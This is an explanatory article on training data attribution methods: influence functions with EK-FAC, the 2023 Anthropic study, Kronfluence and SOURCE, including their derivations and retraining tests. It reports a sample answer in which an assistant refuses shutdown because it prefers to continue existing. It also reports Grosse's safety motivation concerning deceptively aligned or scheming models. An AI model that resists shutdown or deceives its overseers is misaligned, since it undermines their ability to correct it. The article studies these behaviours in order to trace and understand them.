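# SOURCE and Kronfluence, Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae's later work on training data attribution

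## The 2023 influence function study and its limits

Training data attribution (TDA) estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model, usually its output on one particular input, called the query. For example, if a language model outputs a factual error or a statement that it would rather not be switched off, an attribution method scores and ranks the training documents by their estimated contribution to that output. Researchers use these scores to interpret models, find mislabeled examples and choose training data.

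Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his student Juhan Bae have worked on training data attribution for several years. In 2023, they and a team at the AI company Anthropic published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which applied one attribution method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two later projects build on that work. SOURCE (2024) estimates the effect of removing data from any stage of a training run, and Kronfluence is an open-source library for the influence computations used in the 2023 study.

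The most direct way to attribute a behavior is an experiment: take one example out of the training set, train the model again and see what changes. The result is the leave-one-out effect. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the paper that introduced SOURCE, write it as

$$f(z_q, \theta^\star(\mathcal{D} \setminus \{z_m\})) - f(z_q, \theta^\star).$$

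Here $z_m$ is the removed example, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $\theta^\star$ is the parameters that minimize the average loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The function $f$ measures the model's behavior on the query $z_q$, for instance as the log probability of an answer. The experiment requires retraining the model for every example, which is impractical for large models.

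### The influence function

An influence function estimates the same difference without retraining. The derivation gives the example an adjustable weight. At the optimum the gradient of the average loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter, is zero. If the weight of one example drops slightly, the optimum moves to a nearby point where the gradient is zero again, and a standard theorem of calculus (the implicit function theorem) gives the rate of that movement. Extending the rate in a straight line until the example's weight reaches zero yields the estimated effect of removal:

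$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{g}=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star), \qquad \mathbf{q}=\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta^\star).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a single one, $\mathbf{g}$ is the training gradient and $\mathbf{q}$ is the query gradient.

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient points in the direction in which the loss on the removed example rises fastest, and removing the example lets the parameters move that way. How far they move depends on the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the curvature of the loss in every direction of parameter space. The inverse Hessian shrinks the movement in steeply curved directions, where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, and allows more movement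 in flat ones. The query gradient then converts the shift in parameters into a change in the measured behavior.

Dividing by the curvature produces very large shifts in flat directions. If a training gradient has size 1 in two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.0001, the shifts are 0.1 and 10,000 (before the factor $1/N$), so the second would dominate. Practitioners therefore add a small positive number $\lambda$, the damping, to each of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are its curvatures along its principal directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two shifts become about 0.1 and 10. The 2023 study set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue, whereas SOURCE gets a similar effect from the training run itself.

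If a network has not reached a minimum, $\mathbf{H}$ can also have negative eigenvalues, which damping alone may not remove. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $\mathbf{H}$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $\mathbf{G}$, which is derived by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. $\mathbf{G}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\mathbf{G} + \lambda \mathbf{I}$ always has an inverse.

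### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

The remaining obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with billions of parameters, it is too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier work mostly relied on an iterative solver called LiSSA, which often needs thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The 2023 study instead used EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), a compact approximation that came from optimization research.

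EK-FAC first ignores all curvature between different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a single input is the product of two vectors: the activations $a$ that enter the layer and the gradient $s$ with respect to the layer's outputs. The exact block averages over these products. The older K-FAC method assumes that activations and output gradients are independent and averages them separately:

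$$\mathbf{G}_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^\top] = \mathbf{A} \otimes \mathbf{S}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $\mathbf{A}$ by the whole of $\mathbf{S}$, so two small covariance matrices can replace one very large block. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product but re-estimates each eigenvalue as the mean squared size of the gradient along its eigenvector. Inversion then takes little compute. EK-FAC rotates a vector into the eigenvector basis, divides each coordinate by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back.

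A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights (leaving out the bias terms), so its full block has about a million rows and a million columns, or roughly 1.1 trillion entries. EK-FAC instead stores the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$, the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{S}$ and the table of eigenvalues. Each is a 1,024-by-1,024 array of about a million numbers, so together they take up about 350,000 times less space than the full block. They still need three times the memory of the layer's own weights, and for the 52-billion-parameter model Grosse and colleagues had to split each covariance matrix into two smaller blocks.

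Besides the curvature calculation, the other large computational demand was the gradient of every candidate document. Computing these for the whole training corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. The team first used keyword matching to select 10,000 candidates per query, but this favored documents that share words with the query and missed more abstract matches. They then compressed the query gradients so that many fit in memory at once, which let them compute each training gradient once and compare it with all the queries. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a fraction of the corpus.

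### What the study found

The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence-function work had 300 million. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and the score measured how much a training sequence raised the log probability of the completion.

Influence was sparse. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single document dominated. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the completion by about 2.7, and no sequence scored that high for any of the eight queries that the team plotted for the largest model. For famous quotations, however, the scan reliably returned documents containing the exact passage. Grosse and colleagues concluded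 that typical answers do not come from copying a handful of documents, though they could not exclude subtler kinds of memorization.

In larger models, the most influential training sequences were also related to the query more abstractly. In one query, an assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and declines, saying it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two were a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal seems lonely and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The same trend appeared across languages. English documents that influenced the English version of this query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but much more in the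 largest.

The third finding, a surprise, was that training sequences had substantial influence only when the words of the prompt came before those of the completion. The team tested this with an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings that kept the order kept their influence. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence, and removing everything except the name did not change that influence, so the relation itself contributed essentially nothing.

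Grosse (2023), in the December talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, presented the project as work done while visiting Anthropic and gave safety reasons for it. A model's output is only indirect evidence of how it arrives at its answers, and in the extreme case the model could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it works to mislead people about its aims or abilities. Reverse-engineering the whole network would show how it arrives at its answers, but Grosse considers that a very ambitious goal. Attribution starts from a surprising output and works back to the data behind it. On this view, the shutdown answer is worth explaining even if the model has no means of resisting, because a stated wish can shape the model's later reasoning and, eventually, its actions.

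For the shutdown answer and similar cases, the influential documents were mostly fiction about lifelike machines and articles about AI risk. Grosse and colleagues thought this suggested that the model was imitating more than planning. They call the evidence weak, since when a model learns a skill from very many documents, no single document may have a high score.

### A different question from retraining

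All of these findings rest on a formula whose link to retraining was already in doubt. Influence functions predict leave-one-out effects well for simple models such as logistic regression, but earlier experiments had found them unreliable for neural networks, and some researchers called them fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

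- Retraining from scratch can end at a different optimum from the one around which the formula works (the warm-start gap).
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values (the proximity gap).
- Most training stops early, so further training changes the model even if no example is removed (the non-convergence gap).
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves (linearization error).
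- Solvers only approximate the inverse (solver error).

Across the neural networks they tested, the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. The authors concluded that the computation gives a fairly accurate answer, only to a different question. They named the quantity that it does approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i), h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \; - \; \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

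This describes an adjustment to a finished model with parameters $\theta^s$. The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs $h$ on the training inputs $x_i$, measured by a Bregman divergence. The second rewards a higher loss on the example in question, with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for removal, and the third penalizes movement of the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if it had to get worse at one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the solution is $\theta^s$ itself, whether or not training had converged. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show step by step that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is exactly the rate at which this solution starts to move as $\epsilon$ increases from zero.

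For five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the formula's predictions of test loss with three possible ground truths. The figures are Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
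| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The contrast is large, although each comparison used only 20 removed examples, and measurements of leave-one-out effects are themselves noisy. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, falling to 0.52 for LeNet.

The 2023 study used the PBRF as its standard of accuracy. EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and both did better than comparing gradients without the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues explicitly left open how well the PBRF reflects real training. They expected it to miss changes in which several parts of a network must develop together.

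One can object that this leaves the important question unanswered. A developer who wants to know whether deleting some documents would remove a behavior needs to know how a model trained without them would behave, and making a finished model slightly worse at those documents is a different operation. Later results strengthen this objection. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed that the effect of an example fades over further training, which limits what influence functions can predict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found poor performance in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in the approximate inverse, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behavior.

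Bae and colleagues had already argued that the usual applications, such as finding influential or mislabeled examples, do not depend on exact retraining effects. They also argued that leave-one-out retraining is a flawed standard when training stopped early, because it mixes the effect of the missing example with that of training for longer. Schioppa and colleagues found that a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples corrected wrong predictions. Actual training also supported the word-order finding. Grosse recounted that another team fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented relations stated in one order and found that its predictions in the opposite order were no better than chance. Together, these points make a convincing case for using influence scores to rank documents and suggest experiments, but they do not show that the scores can predict what a model trained without the documents would do.

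### What the study left out

Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, but the researchers accept that they probably missed some influence. They mention no code release in the paper. Kronfluence's public repository dates from March 12, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, about seven months after the study appeared.

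The study also covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Many of its queries came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores were for pretrained models, so they indicate where the model learned to produce a response, not why the assistant gave it. Grosse considered the second question more important. If language models ever start scheming against people, Grosse expects the cause to be an unintended consequence of fine-tuning, and wants to be able to trace the effect of each part of that process.

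The formula is poorly suited to that task because it uses only the final parameters and relies on the assumption that they are the single optimum for all the data at once. Bae and colleagues give the example of a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. By the end, it may have partly forgotten the first dataset, so its parameters are no longer optimal for those examples, and the formula can't account for when the model was trained on them.

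## How SOURCE approximates a training run

An influence function estimates how far the optimum would move if one example had less weight. SOURCE instead estimates how far the parameters at the last training step would move, whether or not they have reached an optimum. It starts from an exact calculation called unrolling and replaces the computationally demanding parts with averages.

### Unrolling the updates

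Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step $k$, the optimizer draws a small random batch of $B$ examples, averages their loss gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta_k$ sets the length of the move. To follow one example $z_m$ through this process, Bae and colleagues give it the weight $1+\epsilon$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1+\delta_{ki}\,\epsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_{ki},\theta_k).$$

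Here $z_{ki}$ is the $i$-th example in the batch, and $\delta_{ki}$ is 1 if that example is $z_m$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original run, and setting $\epsilon = -1$ removes $z_m$'s contribution.

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how a small change in weight spreads through the run:

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\epsilon} = (\mathbf{I}-\eta_k\mathbf{H}_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\epsilon} - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,\mathbf{g}_k.$$

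Here $\mathbf{H}_k$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $\mathbf{g}_k$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_m$, both evaluated at the parameters of step $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the number of times $z_m$ appears in the batch. The last term is the change that the example adds at this step. The factor $\mathbf{I}-\eta_k\mathbf{H}_k$ multiplies the change carried over from earlier steps. If the parameters have shifted in a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the shift alters the gradient in that direction, and the next update undoes a fraction $\eta_k\sigma$ of the shift. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each update undoes 20 percent of the remaining shift.

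Applying this rule from the first step to the last gives

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{T-1}\mathbf{H}_{T-1})\cdots(\mathbf{I}-\eta_{k+1}\mathbf{H}_{k+1})\,\mathbf{g}_k.$$

Each term in the sum tracks how a change at one step affects the parameters through all the later updates. As with influence functions, linear extrapolation to $\epsilon=-1$ gives the estimated effect of removing the example, $-d\theta_T/d\epsilon$. Unlike an influence function, the sum depends on the learning rates, the number of steps and the steps at which the example appeared. For example, when a run stops early, the parameters have moved far in high-curvature directions but only a little in low-curvature ones, and the unrolled estimate is likewise small in the low-curvature directions.

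Computing this sum exactly takes a lot of memory. The efficient method is a backward pass, which starts with the query gradient at the last step and multiplies it by the factors in reverse order. One pass gives the effect of every training example on that query, but it needs every intermediate state of the model, because each $\mathbf{H}_k$ and $\mathbf{g}_k$ depends on the parameters at step $k$. For a model with 120 million parameters at four bytes each, storing 10,000 steps would take about 4.8 terabytes. As of 2024, the largest exactly unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters. Some earlier researchers unrolled only the last epoch (the final pass through the data), which misses the effects of earlier training. Another method, HYDRA, set every Hessian to zero, which amounts to assuming that each change to the parameters persists unaltered to the end of training.

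### From steps to segments

An example's effect on a single run depends partly on chance, such as which batches included it. Bae and colleagues therefore estimate its average effect over random choices of batches, from a fixed starting point. They divide the run into $L$ segments and treat the average Hessian $\bar{\mathbf{H}}$, the example's average gradient $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ and the learning rate $\bar\eta$ as constant within each segment. They also treat the gradients and Hessians of different steps as statistically independent. This lets them average each step's factor separately before multiplying, and every averaged factor within a segment is the same matrix, $\mathbf{I}-\bar\eta\bar{\mathbf{H}}$.

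A segment of $K$ steps multiplies any earlier change by this matrix $K$ times:

$$(\mathbf{I}-\bar\eta\bar{\mathbf{H}})^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K\bar{\mathbf{H}}).$$

The pushes within the segment form a geometric series. Since an example appears on average $B/N$ times per batch, the batch size cancels, and the change caused by removal is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\bar\eta\,(\mathbf{I}-\bar\eta\bar{\mathbf{H}})^j\,\bar{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{1}{N}\big(\mathbf{I}-(\mathbf{I}-\bar\eta\bar{\mathbf{H}})^K\big)\bar{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{g}}.$$

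Both expressions depend on the Hessian alone, apart from the gradient, so they reduce to ordinary functions of each eigenvalue $\sigma$. Dropping the bars,

$$F_S(\sigma) = \exp(-\eta K\sigma), \qquad F_r(\sigma) = \frac{1-\exp(-\eta K\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

$F_S$ is the share of an earlier change that survives the segment. $F_r$ is the change that builds up during the segment for a gradient of size 1, before multiplying by $1/N$. In steep directions, $F_r$ approaches $1/\sigma$, as the inverse Hessian does. In flat directions, it levels off at $\eta K$, the distance covered by $K$ steps of size $\eta$, whereas the inverse Hessian grows without limit.

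An influence function with damping $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ has the same two limits, because $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ approaches $1/\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is large and $\eta K$ when $\sigma$ is small. Between these limits, $F_r$ is at most about 30 percent larger. SOURCE with a single segment is therefore nearly a damped influence function, except that it averages the Hessian and gradient over the run instead of using their final values. This also gives a reason for the damping, which practitioners otherwise choose by hand. Damping accounts for how little the parameters move in flat directions when the run is short or the learning rate is low. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for iterative solvers such as LiSSA, where stopping after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ adds a damping of about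 $1/(\alpha J)$.

### A worked example with two stages

Suppose training has a learning rate of 0.1 and lasts 100 steps, so $\eta K = 10$ and the implied damping is 0.1. In a steep direction with $\sigma = 10$, $F_r$ is 0.1, the same as the undamped inverse. In a flat direction with $\sigma = 0.01$, $F_r$ is only about 9.5 because training stops after 100 steps. The undamped inverse is 100, which is the shift that would result if training continued forever.

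If a second stage follows on different data, with the same length, learning rate and curvatures, the surviving share in the steep direction is $\exp(-100)$, which is effectively zero. In the flat direction it is $\exp(-0.1)$, or about 90 percent.

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Undamped inverse | Damped inverse, $\lambda=0.1$ | Change in stage one, $F_r$ | Share surviving stage two, $F_S$ | Change left at the end |
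|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 37% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 90% | 8.6 |

For an example that appears only in stage one, the estimated effect of removal on the query is

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\,\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta_T)^\top\,\exp(-\eta_2K_2\bar{\mathbf{H}}_2)\;F_r(\bar{\mathbf{H}}_1)\,\bar{\mathbf{g}}_1,$$

where $N_1$ is the size of the first dataset and the subscripts on the other symbols mark the stage. The change builds up in stage one and shrinks in stage two according to the curvature of the second dataset's loss. The query gradient then measures what is left.

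If the example appears in several segments, its total effect is the sum of one such term per segment:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{\mathbf{S}}_L\cdots\bar{\mathbf{S}}_{\ell+1}\,F_r(\bar{\mathbf{H}}_\ell)\,\bar{\mathbf{g}}_\ell, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{S}}_\ell=\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar{\mathbf{H}}_\ell).$$

(Bae and colleagues print the factor $1/N$ twice, both in the original paper and in the conference version, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, but the derivation produces it only once.)

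For a language model, the formula implies that a pretraining document's effect on the model survives fine-tuning only in directions where the fine-tuning loss is fairly flat, or where fine-tuning was too short to undo the change. SOURCE averages over all positions within a segment, so it can estimate the remaining effect without a record of which steps used the document, but it can't distinguish an example's first appearance in a segment from its last.

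### Computing it for a real network

SOURCE estimates each segment's averages from checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. It uses the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian described earlier. At every checkpoint, one pass over the data gives the covariance matrices of each layer. SOURCE averages these matrices within a segment, computes the eigenvectors of the averaged matrices, and then re-estimates and averages the eigenvalues. Finally, it applies $F_S$ and $F_r$ to these eigenvalues, whereas the 2023 study divided by the eigenvalue plus $\lambda$.

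The Gauss–Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which matters even more here than for influence functions. In the worked example, an eigenvalue of −1 would make $F_S$ about 22,000, so one segment would multiply an earlier change by that amount. Many runs also use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Bae and colleagues account for it by dividing the learning rate by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient. At the common value of 0.9, the effective learning rate is ten times the nominal one.

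Most large networks, including language models, are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. The update then contains an extra matrix $\mathbf{P}$ that does the rescaling, and the factor for one step becomes $\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}$. Treating $\mathbf{P}$ as constant within a segment leads to the same two functions, now applied to the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{P}^{1/2}\mathbf{H}\mathbf{P}^{1/2}$. The change within a segment is approximately

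$$\frac{1}{N}\big(\bar{\mathbf{H}}+\lambda\bar{\mathbf{P}}^{-1}\big)^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{g}}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

So parameters that get small steps from Adam are damped more heavily. The Adam version is a rougher approximation than the SGD version. EK-FAC does not provide the eigenvectors of the combined matrix, so Bae and colleagues use it only for the inverse. They compute the exponential from a diagonal approximation of the Hessian, which ignores all interactions between parameters. The derivation also ignores the effect that removing an example's gradients would have on $\mathbf{P}$.

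Attributing behavior to the whole run takes about $C$ times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC, where $C$ is the number of checkpoints, because SOURCE estimates the curvature and computes the training gradients separately at each checkpoint. A faster variant averages the parameters within each segment and does these computations once per segment, at the average, which reduces the factor from $C$ to the number of segments, $L$. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments, so the variant would reduce the factor from six to three. To attribute behavior to a single stage, SOURCE needs the training gradients only at that stage's checkpoints.

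SOURCE also requires saved checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and, for Adam, the rescaling matrix. Developers of open-weight models often release only the final parameters. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, points out that users of models such as Llama and Qwen can therefore apply SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning runs. Only the developers of such models can use SOURCE to study what pretraining contributed.

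Exact unrolling has become much more practical since 2024. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied it to an image classifier and to the instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They used an algorithm called REPLAY, which avoids storing every state. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training data for imitation learning, explains that when the backward pass needs a missing state, REPLAY reruns the updates from the most recent checkpoint. This gives the exact derivative, but extrapolating from it to the full removal of training data is still an approximation.

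One backward pass takes about as much compute as training the model, and each query needs its own. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, a single pass can attribute a weighted sum of many queries. Their two methods choose a limited number of these sums and reconstruct the individual scores from them as accurately as possible. They tested both methods on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. SOURCE remains attractive when there are many queries because it can reuse the same curvature estimates for all of them.

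MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predicts how that particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas SOURCE predicts the average outcome over random batches. MAGIC's prediction is more relevant for explaining why a deployed model gave a certain answer, while a developer who plans to retrain from scratch needs the average. MAGIC can provide that too, by averaging over several runs. But it works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures do not, so they often have to be modified first.

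### Where the assumptions can fail

The assumption of constant averages is the most questionable. Bae and colleagues warn that it may be unreasonable for pretraining large transformers, where the Hessian and gradients can change drastically. Most language-model attribution concerns pretraining, but none of their experiments covered it. The largest model they used was a 120-million-parameter GPT-2, which they fine-tuned.

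Averaging the learning rate and curvature over a segment can give the wrong answer when both change within it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.19 for 50 steps and 0.01 for the next 50, while the curvature in one direction is 0.01 and then 0.19. The true surviving share is about 83 percent, but both averages are 0.1, and putting them into $F_S$ gives 37 percent. Splitting the segment in half gives the right answer. Bae and colleagues also suggest using more segments, though this takes more computation. They divided their single-stage runs into equal parts and left finding the best boundaries automatically to future work.

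The independence assumption is also only partly true. Each batch is a new random draw, but the parameters change little from one step to the next, so the gradients and Hessians at neighboring steps are similar. SOURCE ignores these correlations, and Bae and colleagues do not separately measure how much error this causes.

Their tests on linear models are a useful check on the derivation because the Hessian in linear regression does not change as the parameters move. After only three epochs of training, SOURCE with a single segment predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did. The gap shrank with longer training, as the damping formula implies. This supports the account of early stopping but provides little evidence about networks whose curvature changes.

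Wang and colleagues, including Bae and Grosse, tested the curvature approximation separately. They used EK-FAC as a starting point for an iterative solver called ASTRA, which gets closer to the true inverse within a few hundred steps, and used the result in SOURCE. This improved SOURCE's predictions in most settings, most of all for a convolutional image network, where EK-FAC needs additional assumptions. So some of SOURCE's error comes from EK-FAC and can be reduced without changing the segments.

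They also found that influence functions became much less accurate when restricted to steep directions. Flat directions evidently carry much of the useful signal, and they are where the length of training, and therefore SOURCE's damping, matters most.

### Training as random sampling

SOURCE averages over the randomness of training. A later paper, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), with Grosse as one of the senior authors, makes that randomness its main subject. The same dataset can produce different models because the starting parameters and the batches vary, so the paper treats the model from each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means predicting how the whole distribution would change if an example were removed from the dataset.

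An example can matter in this sense without changing the average prediction. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Another experiment used influence functions to pick handwritten digits whose removal should make a network's outputs vary less between runs, and the outputs did vary less after retraining without them.

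This view offers another explanation for the poor leave-one-out results described earlier. Removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution, so it takes many runs to detect the difference, and a low correlation may reflect noise more than a bad method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, but this is weak evidence by itself because the original distribution would also be a close match. Their test with a larger group of removed examples is more informative. On a small dataset about concrete strength, unrolling predicted a distribution closer to that of the retrained models than the original distribution was.

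The theory also connects unrolling to influence functions. For very small steps, the rule for one update turns into a differential equation for $\mathbf{r}$, the change in the parameters caused by removal (before the factor $1/N$):

$$\frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\mathbf{H}(\theta(t))\,\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{g}(\theta(t)),$$

where the time $t$ is the sum of the learning rates so far. The example keeps pushing $\mathbf{r}$ away from zero and the curvature keeps pulling it back. The two balance when $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{g}$, and the solution in the curved directions is the influence function, $\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$.

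Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that SGD approaches this balance, without assuming that the loss is convex or has a single minimum. The proof requires that the learning rates shrink toward zero while their sum grows without limit, and that training converges quickly enough to a local minimum. At that minimum, the example's gradient must have no component in perfectly flat directions, and the other curvatures must not come arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, the unrolled change converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions, which may never settle. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90 percent late in training, and the flat component had almost no effect on the measured outputs.

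A second theorem gives a similar result without unrolling. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which models with lower loss are more probable. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, shifting each trained model by its influence function is the small adjustment that best imitates training with less weight on the example.

Solving the differential equation over a time $\eta K$, with the Hessian and gradient held constant, gives exactly $F_S$ and $F_r$. SOURCE is therefore a solution for a finite training time, in which the curvature changes only at the segment boundaries. The influence function is the limit for infinite time. The theorem does not require constant curvature, so it gives some reason to think that errors in approximating early training fade in steep directions if training goes on long enough.

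However, it gives no bound on the error from the segments, and its guarantee does not cover the cases for which Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE. A run that stops early may be far from the limit. In the worked example, the flat direction had reached only 9.5 of its eventual 100. In a two-stage run, the second stage does not train on an example from the first, so the equation implies that the example's effect eventually disappears in every curved direction. Any remaining effect lies in the perfectly flat directions, which the influence function omits. Omitting them did little harm in the single-stage test on concrete, but they could account for most of the effect of data from an earlier stage.

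## Retraining tests of SOURCE and its rivals

SOURCE predicts how a model would behave after training on different data, so the direct test is to retrain the model and compare its behavior with the prediction. Bae and colleagues first removed training data at random and measured how well each attribution method predicted the results. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and checked whether the retrained model's answer changed.

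### Why the tests remove many examples at once

Leave-one-out retraining would match the definition of attribution most closely, but for neural networks the effect of removing one example is usually too small to measure. Suppose the predictions from training runs on identical data have a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one image shifts the average by 0.001. Measuring that shift with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it. Removing half the dataset has a much larger effect, so it can be measured with far fewer runs.

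Bae and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Elisa Nguyen, Minjoon Seo and Seong Joon Oh in which this noise often hid the effect of a single example. In the tests by Bae's team, all the methods' scores fell sharply when only one example was removed. A check on linear models makes it less likely that the methods are simply bad at predicting the effects of small removals. When the researchers solved those models exactly, which leaves no randomness, influence functions predicted the effect of removing one example very well, and better than the effect of removing many.

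### How the two tests work

The first test uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from Sung Min Park and colleagues, who also built a rival method called TRAK. To compute it, the researchers

1. draw 100 random subsets of the training data, in most tests containing half of the examples;
2. train the model on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average its behavior on the query;
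3. predict the result for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it;
4. compute the rank correlation between the measured and predicted values.

In symbols,

$$\text{LDS}(z_q) = \rho\left(\Big\{\tfrac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{S}_j,\xi_r)\big)\Big\}_{j=1}^{100},\; \Big\{\sum_{z\in\mathcal{S}_j}\tau(z_q,z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{100}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, $\theta(\mathcal{S}_j,\xi_r)$ denotes the parameters after training on subset $\mathcal{S}_j$ with seed $\xi_r$, and $\tau(z_q,z)$ is the predicted effect of including example $z$. A score of 1 means the method put all 100 subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the actual order. The reported score is an average over up to 2,000 queries.

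The number of retrainings per subset, $R$, was 100 for small regression tasks, 20 for the image dataset CIFAR-10, 10 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 5 for text. Each task therefore required between 500 and 10,000 trained models. Averages over few retrainings are noisy, which lowers the score of even a perfect method. Bae and colleagues saw the scores of the better methods rise as they increased $R$, so the scores for text are probably too low.

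For the removal test, they chose 100 test items that models trained with five different seeds had all classified correctly. For each item, they deleted the training examples with the highest positive scores, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the item was misclassified on average. They tried up to six deletion sizes, so testing one method on one dataset could take 1,800 retrainings. As a baseline, they deleted random examples from the same class as the test item.

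### Results for fully trained models

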